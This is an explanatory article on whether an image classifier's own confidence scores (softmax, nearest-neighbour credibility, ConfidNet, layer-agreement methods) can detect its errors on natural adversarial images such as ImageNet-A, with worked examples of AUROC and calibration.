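# Can a convolutional network's own confidence reveal the natural adversarial images it gets wrong?

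## Natural adversarial images, confidence scores and how detection is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of a class, such as "dragonfly", and a number between 0 and 1 that people commonly read as its confidence. Convolutional neural networks are a widely used family of image classifiers. They do well on ordinary test photographs but fail badly on some others that people find easy. Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs with a clear subject, selected because a classifier gets them wrong.

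The best-known collection of natural adversarial images is ImageNet-A, 7,500 photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered from public websites for *Natural Adversarial Examples*. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, classifies one of them, a photograph of a dragonfly, as a manhole cover with 99% confidence. Someone who saw only the label and the confidence would have no reason to doubt the answer. The question is whether another number computed from the same network would have revealed the mistake. Such a number is a self-assessment score, which should be higher when the network's answer is right than when it is wrong. It can be computed from the network's output, from the values inside the network, or from an estimate of which pixels led to the prediction. Each score must be judged against the plain confidence that the network already supplies.

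### From a photograph to a confidence score

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a stack of layers. In the first layer each unit computes a weighted sum over a small patch, and the same weights slide across the whole picture, so that a unit which responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to it everywhere. Later layers apply the same operation to the results of earlier ones. The values that all these units take for a given image are its activations. In ResNet-50 the last set of activations is a list of 2,048 numbers, and a final layer turns that list into one number per class, the logit $z_k$ for class $k$. The softmax function then converts the $K$ logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

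$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

$$\text{MSP} = \max_k \, p_k$$

If three classes have logits 5, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and the MSP is 148.4 divided by their sum, or 0.94. Raising the top logit to 6 increases the MSP to 0.98. Subtracting 6 from all three original logits gives −1, −4 and −5 but leaves the MSP at 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The MSP therefore reflects how far the top class is ahead of the others, but not how strong the evidence was for any of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) illustrate this with a classifier of handwritten digits, whose average MSP on random noise was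 91%.

Softmax thresholding is the simplest way to use this number. The operator picks a value, say 0.8, accepts every prediction whose MSP exceeds it, and discards the rest or sends them to a person. It needs no extra training and no access to the network's internals, so it serves as the baseline for more elaborate methods.

### How Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard classification task has 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues kept 200 of these, chosen so that confusing any two would be an obvious blunder. We learn much more about a classifier's faults when it mistakes a Persian cat for a candle than when it mistakes a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also dropped rare classes ("snow leopard"), classes that had changed much since 2012 ("iPod"), classes that often appear in the background ("valley")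 and classes that tend to overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb".

The photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website with millions of user-labelled animal pictures. User labels and tags supplied each photograph's presumed true class. The ordinary ImageNet test set would not have been enough, because the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no images.

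Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the images with two ResNet-50s, both pretrained on the full 1,000-class task. They fine-tuned one on the 200 classes and ignored the remaining 800 logits of the other. Each network classified ten crops of every image, and they discarded the image if either network classified any crop correctly or assigned the correct class a probability above 15%. Some confusions, such as that between Persian cat and lynx, were far too common, so they kept at most 15 examples of each. From the remaining images, they selected by hand those that were valid, high-quality and showed a single class. Graduate students labelled the images over several months.

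The dragonfly class began with 81,413 downloaded pictures. A basic filter left 8,925, the shortlist held 1,452, and the final selection came to 80, about one in a thousand of the downloads, though the paper notes that hundreds more would have qualified. ImageNet-A is therefore a poor guide to how often a classifier goes wrong on dragonflies. It is meant to measure something close to the worst case with real photographs. The later conference version, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), adds that the filtering should limit spurious cues, which are incidental features that make an image easy to classify for the wrong reasons.

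The detailed description of these steps doesn't mention selecting images by the network's confidence in its *wrong* answer. If a step had done so, a confidence threshold would fail on ImageNet-A by construction, and we would learn nothing from the failure. The 15% rule caps the probability of the correct class, which leaves at least 85% to be split in any way among the other 199 classes. An image can pass whether the network gives 99% to a wrong class such as "manhole cover" or no more than 10% to any class.

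Readers have interpreted the selection procedure differently. In the paper's fuller account, "we select low-confidence images" refers to low confidence in the correct class, although the sentence on its own might suggest a preference for errors made with low confidence. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, also takes it to mean confidence in the correct class. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, instead say that the filter also deleted images that ResNet-50 had misclassified with low confidence. That would make ImageNet-A a set of confident errors, but the original description does not support their account.

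The cap may still have an indirect effect. If the correct class has a probability of 40%, the wrong one can have at most 60%, so a rule that removes such near misses removes errors with a limited MSP and keeps the most confident ones. ImageNet-A therefore seems likely to lean somewhat towards confident mistakes, but it also includes less confident ones. In three examples from Li and colleagues, a ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, labelled a stingray "volcano" at 0.878, a lynx "park bench" at 0.728 and a garter snake "stone wall" at 0.322. The correct class never got more than 0.03. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught only the garter snake.

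### Attacked images and ImageNet-O

The word "adversarial" comes from work on deliberate attacks. An attacker starts with a picture, computes how each pixel would have to change for the classifier to fail, and applies that change within a strict size limit, such as a maximum change to any one pixel. The result usually looks the same to a person as the original. With a natural adversarial image, there is no computed change, and the adversary only chooses the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat an observation from earlier work that a real attacker may need nothing more, because anyone who can submit any picture can reuse a natural image that the classifier is known to get wrong.

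A computed perturbation can leave traces in pixels or activations that ordinary photographs lack, and a detector can use them. The photographs in ImageNet-A carry no traces of tampering, so good performance on attacked images is not evidence that a detector will work on ImageNet-A. Both kinds of image transfer, meaning that they also fool networks that weren't used to create or select them. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that played no part in the filtering, gets about 2% of ImageNet-A right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually exceed 90% on standard test images from the same 200 classes.

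ImageNet-O, the companion set to ImageNet-A, has 2,000 images from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection made in the same way as the 1,000-class ImageNet, with everything that belongs to the 1,000 classes removed. A standard network cannot classify these images correctly because the right label is not on its list, so the best it can do is return a low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images by confidence, keeping those to which a ResNet-50 gave a high MSP for some known class, and then picked good ones by hand. Softmax thresholding's poor results on ImageNet-O are therefore partly a product of how the images were chosen. This objection applies much less to results on ImageNet-A.

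### Counting pairs: AUROC and AUPR

To compare two scores, one could fix a threshold for each and count mistakes, but the outcome would depend on the thresholds. The usual remedy is to sweep through all of them. At each threshold, compute the share of correct predictions that the rule accepts (the true positive rate) and the share of wrong predictions that it also accepts (the false positive rate). Plotted against each other, these two rates trace the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The area has a meaning that needs no curve: it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $S$ for the score of a correct prediction and $E$ for that of an error,

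$$\text{AUROC} = P(S > E) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(S = E)$$

A perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and a coin toss has 0.5. Papers often print the same figures as percentages.

Suppose a network makes seven predictions. The four correct ones have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the three wrong ones have scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.5. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair a correct prediction with a wrong one, and a pair is in the right order if the correct prediction has the higher score. The correct prediction at 0.9 is higher than the errors at 0.85 and 0.5, so two of its pairs are in order. Those at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 are higher than only the error at 0.5, so each adds one more. Five of the twelve pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 5/12, or about 0.42.

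When the AUROC is below 0.5, rejecting low-confidence predictions can lower the accuracy of those that remain. Without a threshold, four of the seven predictions (57%) are right. With a threshold of 0.82, the operator accepts the predictions at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, and only one of those three (33%) is right. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 7/12, or 0.58, but the operator would have to know beforehand that the order was reversed, and on a different batch of images it might not be.

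Hendrycks and Gimpel also use the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR. Precision is the share of flagged items that the detector was right to flag, and recall is the share of target items that it found. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR about equal to the targets' share of all items, so readers need to know that share to interpret the figure. When the test mixes the 2,000 images of ImageNet-O with 10,000 ordinary ones, the chance level is 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%. The AUPR also depends on which items are the targets. If they are the errors, a classifier that is always wrong gets the maximum AUPR, whatever score it uses. The AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when correct and wrong predictions swap roles and the sign of the score is reversed.

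Some papers use other summary measures. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the *n*% of images with the highest MSP, measure accuracy on them for every *n*, and report the area under the resulting curve, which they abbreviate AURRA. *RAT* (2025), a paper on detecting misclassifications, reports AUROC, FPR95 and AURC. FPR95 is the share of errors accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. AURC is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of acceptance.

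### The softmax baseline on ordinary errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well MSP works on its own. Their image tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small colour pictures in 10 and 100 classes. The CIFAR classifier was a residual convolutional network, like ResNet-50, and the digit classifier was a simpler network without convolutions. They ran each trained network on its own test set, split the predictions into right and wrong, and compared the MSPs of the two groups. The errors were ordinary ones, because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures and nobody had chosen them for difficulty.

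| Test set | Error rate | AUROC of MSP | Average MSP of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

MSP became the baseline because of the results in the AUROC column. On CIFAR-10, a correct prediction gets a higher score than a wrong one 93% of the time, and the AUPR for finding errors is 43%, against 5% for random guessing. The last column looks much worse, because the network's average confidence in its wrong answers is 80%. It is badly overconfident about them, and a person who took its confidence at face value would trust most of its mistakes.

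### Ranking and calibration

Both columns can be true at once because they measure different properties. Ranking concerns the order of the scores: do correct answers come out above wrong ones? Calibration concerns their size. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives the standard definition, in which $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence:

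$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Of all predictions made at 0.8, in other words, 80% should be right.

A confidence score can separate correct answers from wrong ones without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. If every correct answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, the AUROC is 1 and a threshold of 0.97 separates them perfectly, but the scores are badly calibrated because answers given 0.95 confidence are always wrong. Conversely, a network that gives 0.7 to every image and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of correct and wrong answers is tied.

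Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that calibration had worsened in modern networks even as they made fewer mistakes, and that a simple fix called temperature scaling often worked best. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes the method as dividing all the logits by a single positive constant $T$, tuned after training. A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which reduces overconfidence. The predicted class stays the same because dividing by a positive constant does not change which logit is largest.

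Temperature scaling can change the order of the images. Compare image A, with logits 2, 1 and −10, and image B, with logits 1.8, 0 and 0. At $T = 1$ their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.75, so B ranks higher. At $T = 2$ they are 0.62 and 0.55, so A ranks higher. Image A has one class with a logit close to the top one, while B has two classes with logits further below the top, and a higher temperature gives such classes more weight. Temperature scaling can therefore move the AUROC a little in either direction, but it isn't designed to improve the order.

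If MSP is perfectly calibrated on a set of images, the share of right answers rises with the score by definition, so the AUROC cannot fall below 0.5 except through the noise of a small sample. An AUROC clearly under 0.5 therefore proves that the network is miscalibrated *on that set*, even if someone has tuned its temperature carefully on ordinary images. A miscalibrated network need not have an AUROC under 0.5, as the example with 0.99 and 0.95 shows. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* applies temperature scaling to every classifier before searching for confident mistakes, so that the mistakes it finds are not merely a symptom of poor calibration.

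### Three detection tasks under one name

Papers use "detection" for at least three tasks, which differ in what should receive a high score and what should receive a low one. It is easy to quote a good result on one task as if it were a result on another.

| Task | Should score high | Should score low |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Right answers in a set | Wrong answers in the same set |
| Shift detection | Ordinary ImageNet images | ImageNet-A images |
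| Unknown-class detection | Images of the classes the network learned | Images of any other class, as in ImageNet-O |

Hendrycks and Gimpel already treated error detection separately from the detection of unfamiliar inputs, which covers the other two rows. Their attempt to improve on MSP shows why the two should be kept separate. They added a component to the digit classifier, trained partly on distorted images, that reconstructs the input from the network's internal values and rates how normal the input is. The average AUROC for telling digits from foreign images and noise rose from 93% to 100%. They did not test the component on wrong answers within the digit set, so the gain is not evidence of better error detection.

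Error detection and shift detection can require opposite decisions about the same image. The largest network that Orhan tested was trained on about a billion Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet, and it classified 61.0% of ImageNet-A correctly. A perfect shift detector would reject all 7,500 images, including the roughly 4,575 that the network got right and that a perfect error detector would keep.

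Error detection is the task that tests whether a network's own scores reveal its mistakes, but it is nearly impossible to score for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. The AUROC compares correct predictions with wrong ones, and the filtering removed the images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.00% for the standard ResNet-50, which leaves no pairs to compare and makes the AUROC zero divided by zero. Other copies of the same architecture do slightly better. *Multilayer Dense Connections for Hierarchical Concept Classification* (2020) reports 0.73%, or about 55 images, for a ResNet-50 downloaded from the TensorFlow website, and Hendrycks and colleagues list one at 2.17%, or about 163 images.

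An AUROC computed from so few correct answers is imprecise. For a score that carries no information, the standard error is $\sqrt{(m+n+1)/(12mn)}$, where $m$ is the number of correct predictions and $n$ the number of wrong ones. With $m = 55$ and $n = 7{,}445$, the standard error is 0.04, so values from 0.42 to 0.58 are consistent with guessing. The 55 correct answers are also unusual, because two networks of the same design had failed ten times on each of those images.

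One way around the difficulty is to test a network that was not used in the filtering and gets more of the set right. Orhan's ResNeXt-101, trained without the Instagram pictures, reached 10.2% accuracy, which gives about 765 correct answers to compare with the errors. Such comparisons must account for the number of classes, because a softmax over 200 classes gives different MSPs from a softmax over 1,000 and sometimes ranks the images in a different order. Orhan counted only the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, in effect setting the other 800 outputs to zero.

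The other way is to pool ImageNet-A with ordinary ImageNet images, so that the correct answers come from the ordinary set and most of the wrong ones from ImageNet-A. This gives a usable AUROC for ResNet-50, but the task is now close to shift detection. A score could do well because iNaturalist and Flickr pictures differ from ImageNet's in framing or background, even if it can't tell whether a particular answer is right.

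## Scores built from activations, tested on ordinary errors and attacked images

MSP is computed at the network's last step, and softmax discards much of what the earlier steps produced. Other self-assessment scores use the activations inside the network. If a network correctly calls a picture a cat, the picture's activations should closely resemble those of the cat pictures in the training set. If they look more like those of dogs, or like nothing in the training set, there is less reason to trust the answer.

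Researchers have tested most of these scores on small, simple pictures from MNIST (digits) and CIFAR, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had already used, and from SVHN (photographed house numbers), GTSRB (traffic signs) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The wrong answers in these tests were mostly ordinary errors or caused by computed attacks.

### Nearest neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, looked for support in the training data at every layer. They took a trained network, ran all the training images through it and stored the activations. For a new image their method, DkNN for short, finds the 75 training images with the most similar activations at each layer and collects their labels. For every candidate class $j$ it then counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity of image $x$ with class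 $j$:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\right|$$

Here $l$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$, with repeats.

A raw count is hard to interpret because some data sets are messier than others. Papernot and McDaniel therefore computed the same count for a calibration set of 750 labelled images (850 for the traffic signs) that the network had not trained on, using each image's true class. With $A$ for the set of calibration counts, the empirical p-value of class $j$ is the share of them that are at least as high as the new image's count:

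$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

DkNN predicts the class with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the credibility of the prediction.

Suppose a digit network has four layers and an image has 300 neighbours across them, 285 of which are sevens. The nonconformity with "7" is the number of neighbours that are not sevens, which is 15. If 600 of the 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 15 or more, the credibility of "7" is 0.8. If only 150 of the neighbours were sevens, the nonconformity would be 150. Perhaps 15 calibration images would have a nonconformity at least that high, and the credibility would be 0.02.

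When calibration counts rarely tie, the p-value of the true class is spread about evenly between 0 and 1 on ordinary images, so it averages about 0.5 even if the network is nearly always right. Credibility therefore doesn't estimate the chance that the answer is right, which makes its average hard to compare with the average maximum softmax probability (MSP). Papernot and McDaniel made this comparison on unfamiliar images. CIFAR-10 pictures had an average credibility of 15% and an average MSP of 52% on their SVHN network, and pictures of letters had averages of 6% and 33% on their MNIST network. Low credibility is desirable on unfamiliar images, but credibility also tends to be lower than MSP on ordinary ones. Determining which score better separates the two groups would require AUROCs rather than averages.

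On ordinary test images, the softmax probabilities were closer to perfect calibration than the credibilities. Papernot and McDaniel preferred credibility because its values covered the whole range, while the softmax probability was almost always above 0.8. They also searched for predictions with high credibility that contradicted the official label. In the examples they show, the official label was wrong or the digit was ambiguous.

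The DkNN tests used images attacked by three methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in smaller steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for a very small change that alters the prediction. DkNN can overrule the network's answer because an attacked image often still has neighbours from its original class in the early layers. On SVHN, the network classified 4.7% of the CW images correctly, and DkNN classified 80.5% correctly. For BIM images, accuracy rose only from 4.7% to 17.9%. On attacked traffic signs, most of DkNN's credibility scores were below 0.5, while the softmax often gave the wrong class a probability above 0.9 after FGSM or BIM.

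An attacker who knows about DkNN can target the activations. Papernot and McDaniel altered images so that their first-layer activations matched those of a picture from another class. This changed DkNN's answer for 19.6% of the MNIST images and 70.0% of the SVHN images. Many of the altered digits looked ambiguous to people or looked like the wrong digit, so the attack had partly changed what the picture showed. The experiment also shows that DkNN's check won't catch an image whose activations are typical of the wrong class.

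### Clusters in place of neighbours

DkNN has to keep the activations of all training images and search them once per layer. In 2022, Lehmann and Ebner replaced the search with clusters in *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference*. At each layer, they compressed the training activations to two dimensions and grouped them with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of $k$ centres. They recorded which classes each cluster contained, ignoring any class whose share was at most a threshold $t$, such as 5%.

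A new image falls into one cluster at each layer. If no class is present in all of those clusters, the image gets a credibility of 0. Otherwise the score is

$$\text{credib}(x) = \max_c \sum_{l} w_l \, q_l(c, h_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the image's cluster at layer $l$ and $q_l(c, h_l)$ is the share of class $c$'s calibration images that fell into the same cluster. If that share is 0 at any layer, the credibility is again 0. The weights $w_l$ add up to 1 and are higher for layers whose clusters are each dominated by a single class. Suppose there are two layers with weights 0.2 and 0.8, and that 30% of the calibration cats share the image's cluster at the first layer and 90% at the second. The credibility of "cat" is then 0.06 + 0.72 = 0.78.

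The table gives average scores for DkNN and for the cluster method with $t$ at 5%, and the time needed to process the ordinary test images. The foreign pictures are Japanese characters for the MNIST network, CIFAR-10 pictures for the SVHN network and SVHN pictures for the CIFAR-10 network.

| Network's data | Score | Ordinary images | Foreign pictures | BIM images | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
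| MNIST | DkNN | 0.799 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 304 |
| MNIST | Clusters | 0.882 | 0.124 | 0.165 | 24 |
| SVHN | DkNN | 0.501 | 0.146 | 0.309 | 1,138 |
| SVHN | Clusters | 0.635 | 0.233 | 0.500 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN | 0.526 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 681 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clusters | 0.749 | 0.452 | 0.442 | 143 |

Clustering made the computation about 12 to 14 times faster on the digits and nearly five times faster on CIFAR-10, but it didn't clearly improve the separation between ordinary and attacked images. On SVHN, the gap between ordinary and BIM images shrank from 0.19 to 0.14. Raising $t$ to 10% lowered the BIM average to 0.289, but the average for ordinary SVHN images also fell to 0.451.

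The DkNN rows also help interpret the averages from 2018. Ordinary SVHN images had an average credibility of only 50%, so an average of 15% on foreign pictures is a drop of about 35 points. The MSP had a fairly similar drop, from values mostly above 80% to 52%. Lehmann and Ebner did not compare their score with MSP. They also averaged over whole test sets, combining right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from their results whether credibility falls on ordinary errors.

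### A second network trained to predict correctness

Instead of designing a measure of similarity by hand, one can train another network to find the signs of error in the activations. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, began with the familiar weakness of MSP, that it is often high for wrong answers too. They proposed to use the probability that the network gives to the *correct* class $y^*$, which they called the true class probability:

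$$\text{TCP}(x, y^*) = p_{y^*}$$

TCP equals MSP when the prediction is correct and is lower when it is wrong. If TCP is above 1/2, no other class can have a larger probability, so the prediction must be correct. If TCP is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have more than $1/K$, so the prediction must be wrong. Between those limits, either is possible. With ten classes and a TCP of 0.3, the prediction is correct if the next most probable class has 0.2, but wrong if another class has 0.6.

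Nobody knows the correct class of a new image, so TCP has to be estimated. ConfidNet, the network that Corbière and colleagues built for this purpose, has five fully connected layers. It takes the activations of the classifier's penultimate layer and returns an estimate $\hat{c}$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average squared difference from the true value over the $N$ training images:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{c}(x_i) - \text{TCP}(x_i, y_i^*)\right)^2$$

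The classifier stays fixed throughout ConfidNet's training, so its predictions don't change. The last stage of that training adjusts a separate copy of the classifier's convolutional layers, which only ConfidNet uses.

ConfidNet was tested on ordinary errors, using small convolutional networks for the digits and the 16-layer convolutional network VGG-16 for the CIFAR pictures. The AUPR in the table is calculated with errors as the positive class.

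| Test set | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR, MSP | AUPR, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.63% | 98.82% | 35.05% | 45.89% |
| SVHN | 93.20% | 93.44% | 48.18% | 50.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.53% | 92.12% | 45.36% | 49.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.67% | 86.28% | 71.99% | 73.68% |

ConfidNet was better in every row, but no AUROC rose by as much as one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, it correctly ordered about six more of every thousand pairs of one correct answer and one error. The AUPR gains are larger because that measure depends heavily on whether the lowest-scoring images are errors. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct CIFAR-100 answers, the share of errors accepted fell from 67.9% to 63.0%.

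The same experiments included the Trust Score, an earlier nearest-neighbour method. It divides an image's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. Its AUROC was 88.5% on CIFAR-10 and 84.2% on CIFAR-100, both below MSP's. Corbière and colleagues suggested that distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, which may affect any score based on raw distances between activations.

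ConfidNet has few errors to learn from. VGG-16 classified 95.56% of the CIFAR-100 training images correctly, but only 65.96% of a held-out set. Training ConfidNet on held-out images instead raised its AUPR on CIFAR-100 by 0.17 points. On MNIST it lowered the AUPR by almost 10 points, because a good digit classifier makes few mistakes on any small set. The TCP target eases the problem somewhat because it reflects how close each answer came to being wrong. Training on right-or-wrong labels gave an AUPR of 47.95% on CIFAR-10, two points lower than training on TCP.

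Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) used a similar method with a much simpler input, the logits alone, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*. They found that the overall level of the logits helps to identify mistakes, although it has no effect on MSP. In their MNIST network, the largest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits, 10.8 for BIM images and 3.4 for DeepFool images. The DeepFool attack pushes a picture just across the nearest boundary between two classes.

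They trained a network with three layers of 128 units to return 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a residual network for CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Source of the wrong answers | MSP | Network on logits |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with an added black patch | 67.6% | 69.8% |
| FGSM | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| BIM | 14.4% | 97.9% |
| DeepFool | 95.0% | 89.0% |

MSP was far below chance on the BIM images. In about 86 of every 100 pairs, the attacked image had a higher MSP than the correctly classified one. BIM can keep raising the probability of the wrong class after the prediction has changed, whereas DeepFool stops near the boundary, where the winning class is barely ahead. Reversing the MSP would raise its AUROC to 85.6% on BIM images but lower it to 5% on DeepFool images. MSP can also fall below chance without an attack. On the MNIST network, its AUROC was 24.1% when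 the wrong inputs were normally distributed random noise.

The small network was trained on 700 examples of every kind of failure that appeared in the test, including BIM images. The 97.9% therefore shows that logits contain enough information to identify a *known* attack, but not that the network could spot a kind of failure absent from its training. In the row closest to ordinary errors, the gain was about two points, and even those errors were partly artificial, since Aigrain and Detyniecki produced them by covering part of each image with a black square.

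### Agreement between layers

DkNN adds up the neighbours from all layers in a single count. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, gives each layer a separate vote. At each layer, their system SelfChecker++ estimates how densely each class's training activations are packed around a new image's activation, by placing a small bell curve on each training point and averaging the curves for each class. The class with the highest density is that layer's inferred class.

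Not all layers are equally useful for all classes. For each class, SelfChecker++ therefore tries every combination of layers on a validation set and keeps the one that detects errors best. When the network predicts class $\hat{y}$, the confidence is

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{number of layers chosen for } \hat{y} \text{ whose inferred class is } \hat{y}}{\text{number of layers chosen for } \hat{y}}$$

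Suppose the network predicts "cat" and the search chose five layers for cats. If only two of them infer "cat", $\gamma$ is 0.4. A value below 0.5 raises a provisional alarm, which a second vote can cancel to reduce false alarms. After an alarm, a generative network produces a cleaned-up version of the image and the classifier processes that version, but this does not affect the alarm.

For a 16-layer network, the search covers 65,535 combinations per class, which is a lot for a validation set of 10,000 images. The reported results come from separate test images, so the search cannot have inflated them. Xiao and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On average, SelfChecker++ flagged 63.1% of the errors and 5.8% of the correct answers. With a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, it caught roughly 413 of 792 errors and raised 59 false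 alarms among more than 9,000 correct answers. It did much worse with a small network on CIFAR-100, flagging 92% of the errors but also 48% of the correct answers.

The summary measure is the F1-score, which combines the share of errors that the system catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. SelfChecker++ averaged 67.9% and ConfidNet 58.8%. The comparison does not include MSP, but ConfidNet had beaten MSP by a small margin on the same kind of data, so SelfChecker++ might beat it too. However, the F1-score measures performance at a single threshold and does not measure how well a system ranks images at other thresholds. On a mixture of attacked images, SelfChecker++ averaged 80.1%, against 45.5% for DISSECTOR, another system that uses internal layers.

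A newer method keeps more detail from each layer than a single vote. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, published in December 2025, introduced Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring, or MACS. It first compresses the input to a layer, keeping the directions that matter most to that layer's weights. A clustering model then returns a list $m$ of the degrees to which the image belongs to each cluster. From the training images, MACS also has a table $U$ that gives the share of each class in each cluster. Multiplying the two yields an estimate of the class probabilities from that layer alone:

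$$g = U m$$

Placing these estimates side by side for all the layers gives the classification map $G$, a grid with one row per class and one column per layer. For each class, MACS adds up the maps of the training images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, and rescales every column to add up to 1. The result is the class's proto-map $P$, a record of how its typical members pass through the network. The score is the cosine similarity between the image's map and the proto-map of the predicted class:

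$$s = \frac{\sum_{k,j} P_{kj}\, G_{kj}}{\lVert P \rVert \, \lVert G \rVert}$$

A small example has two classes, cat and dog, and two layers. The proto-map for cats has columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1), because the first layer separates the classes poorly and the second separates them well. An image with columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.99. Another image has the same second column but (0.1, 0.9) in the first, so its first-layer activations look like a dog's. It scores 0.82, even though its second-layer activations look like a cat's.

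Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on CIFAR-100 with VGG16 and with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which does not rely on convolutions. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack closely related to BIM. The figures are AUROCs.

| Wrong answers | VGG16, MSP | VGG16, MACS | ViT-B/16, MSP | ViT-B/16, MACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 87% | 83% | 90% | 87% |
| BIM | 51% | 78% | 56% | 85% |
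| PGD | 50% | 79% | 55% | 87% |
| CW | 96% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepFool | 96% | 93% | 93% | 95% |

MSP was better than MACS on ordinary errors with both networks, though MACS was slightly better at one threshold. When both scores accepted 95% of VGG16's correct answers, MACS accepted 63% of the errors and MSP accepted 65%. On BIM and PGD images, MSP was close to guessing and MACS was far better. Capelli and colleagues attribute the pattern to the attacks. With the settings they used, CW and DeepFool left the wrong class only slightly ahead, which gives a low MSP. BIM and PGD produced confident mistakes, which are hard to detect from the output alone.

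That looks promising for natural adversarial images, many of which also have a high MSP. But the similarity may be superficial, because BIM images contain a computed pattern that natural ones lack. Detecting BIM's confident mistakes also may not require activations. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's output for an image with its output for filtered copies, reached 89% on BIM and 91% on PGD with VGG16, higher than MACS on both.

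### Comparisons across many scores

The experiments with MACS also included a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a class's training activations spread in each direction. A version that combined several layers and learned from example photographs of places separated such photographs from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 99% on VGG16. When the same kind of detector was trained on ordinary errors instead, it reached only 61% at detecting them. A simpler version, which used only the activations just before the logits, got 46% on ordinary errors, slightly below chance. Capelli and colleagues note that the detector's designers had not intended it for this task. Images far from the training data are easy to find by distance, but errors on familiar kinds of image may be no further away than correct answers.

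Researchers try to catch a classifier's failures by estimating the network's uncertainty, training scores that predict correctness, or detecting inputs unlike the training data. They had tended to test these approaches on different kinds of failure and against different competing methods. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger et al., 2023) compared the methods in a common evaluation and found that the plain softmax score performed best overall.

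This result makes it hard to generalise from the favourable numbers in individual papers. ConfidNet did make small gains over MSP on the data sets its designers used, but those gains don't imply an advantage on other kinds of failure. An overall ranking has the opposite limitation, because it can hide the fact that a score does very well in one setting and badly in the rest.

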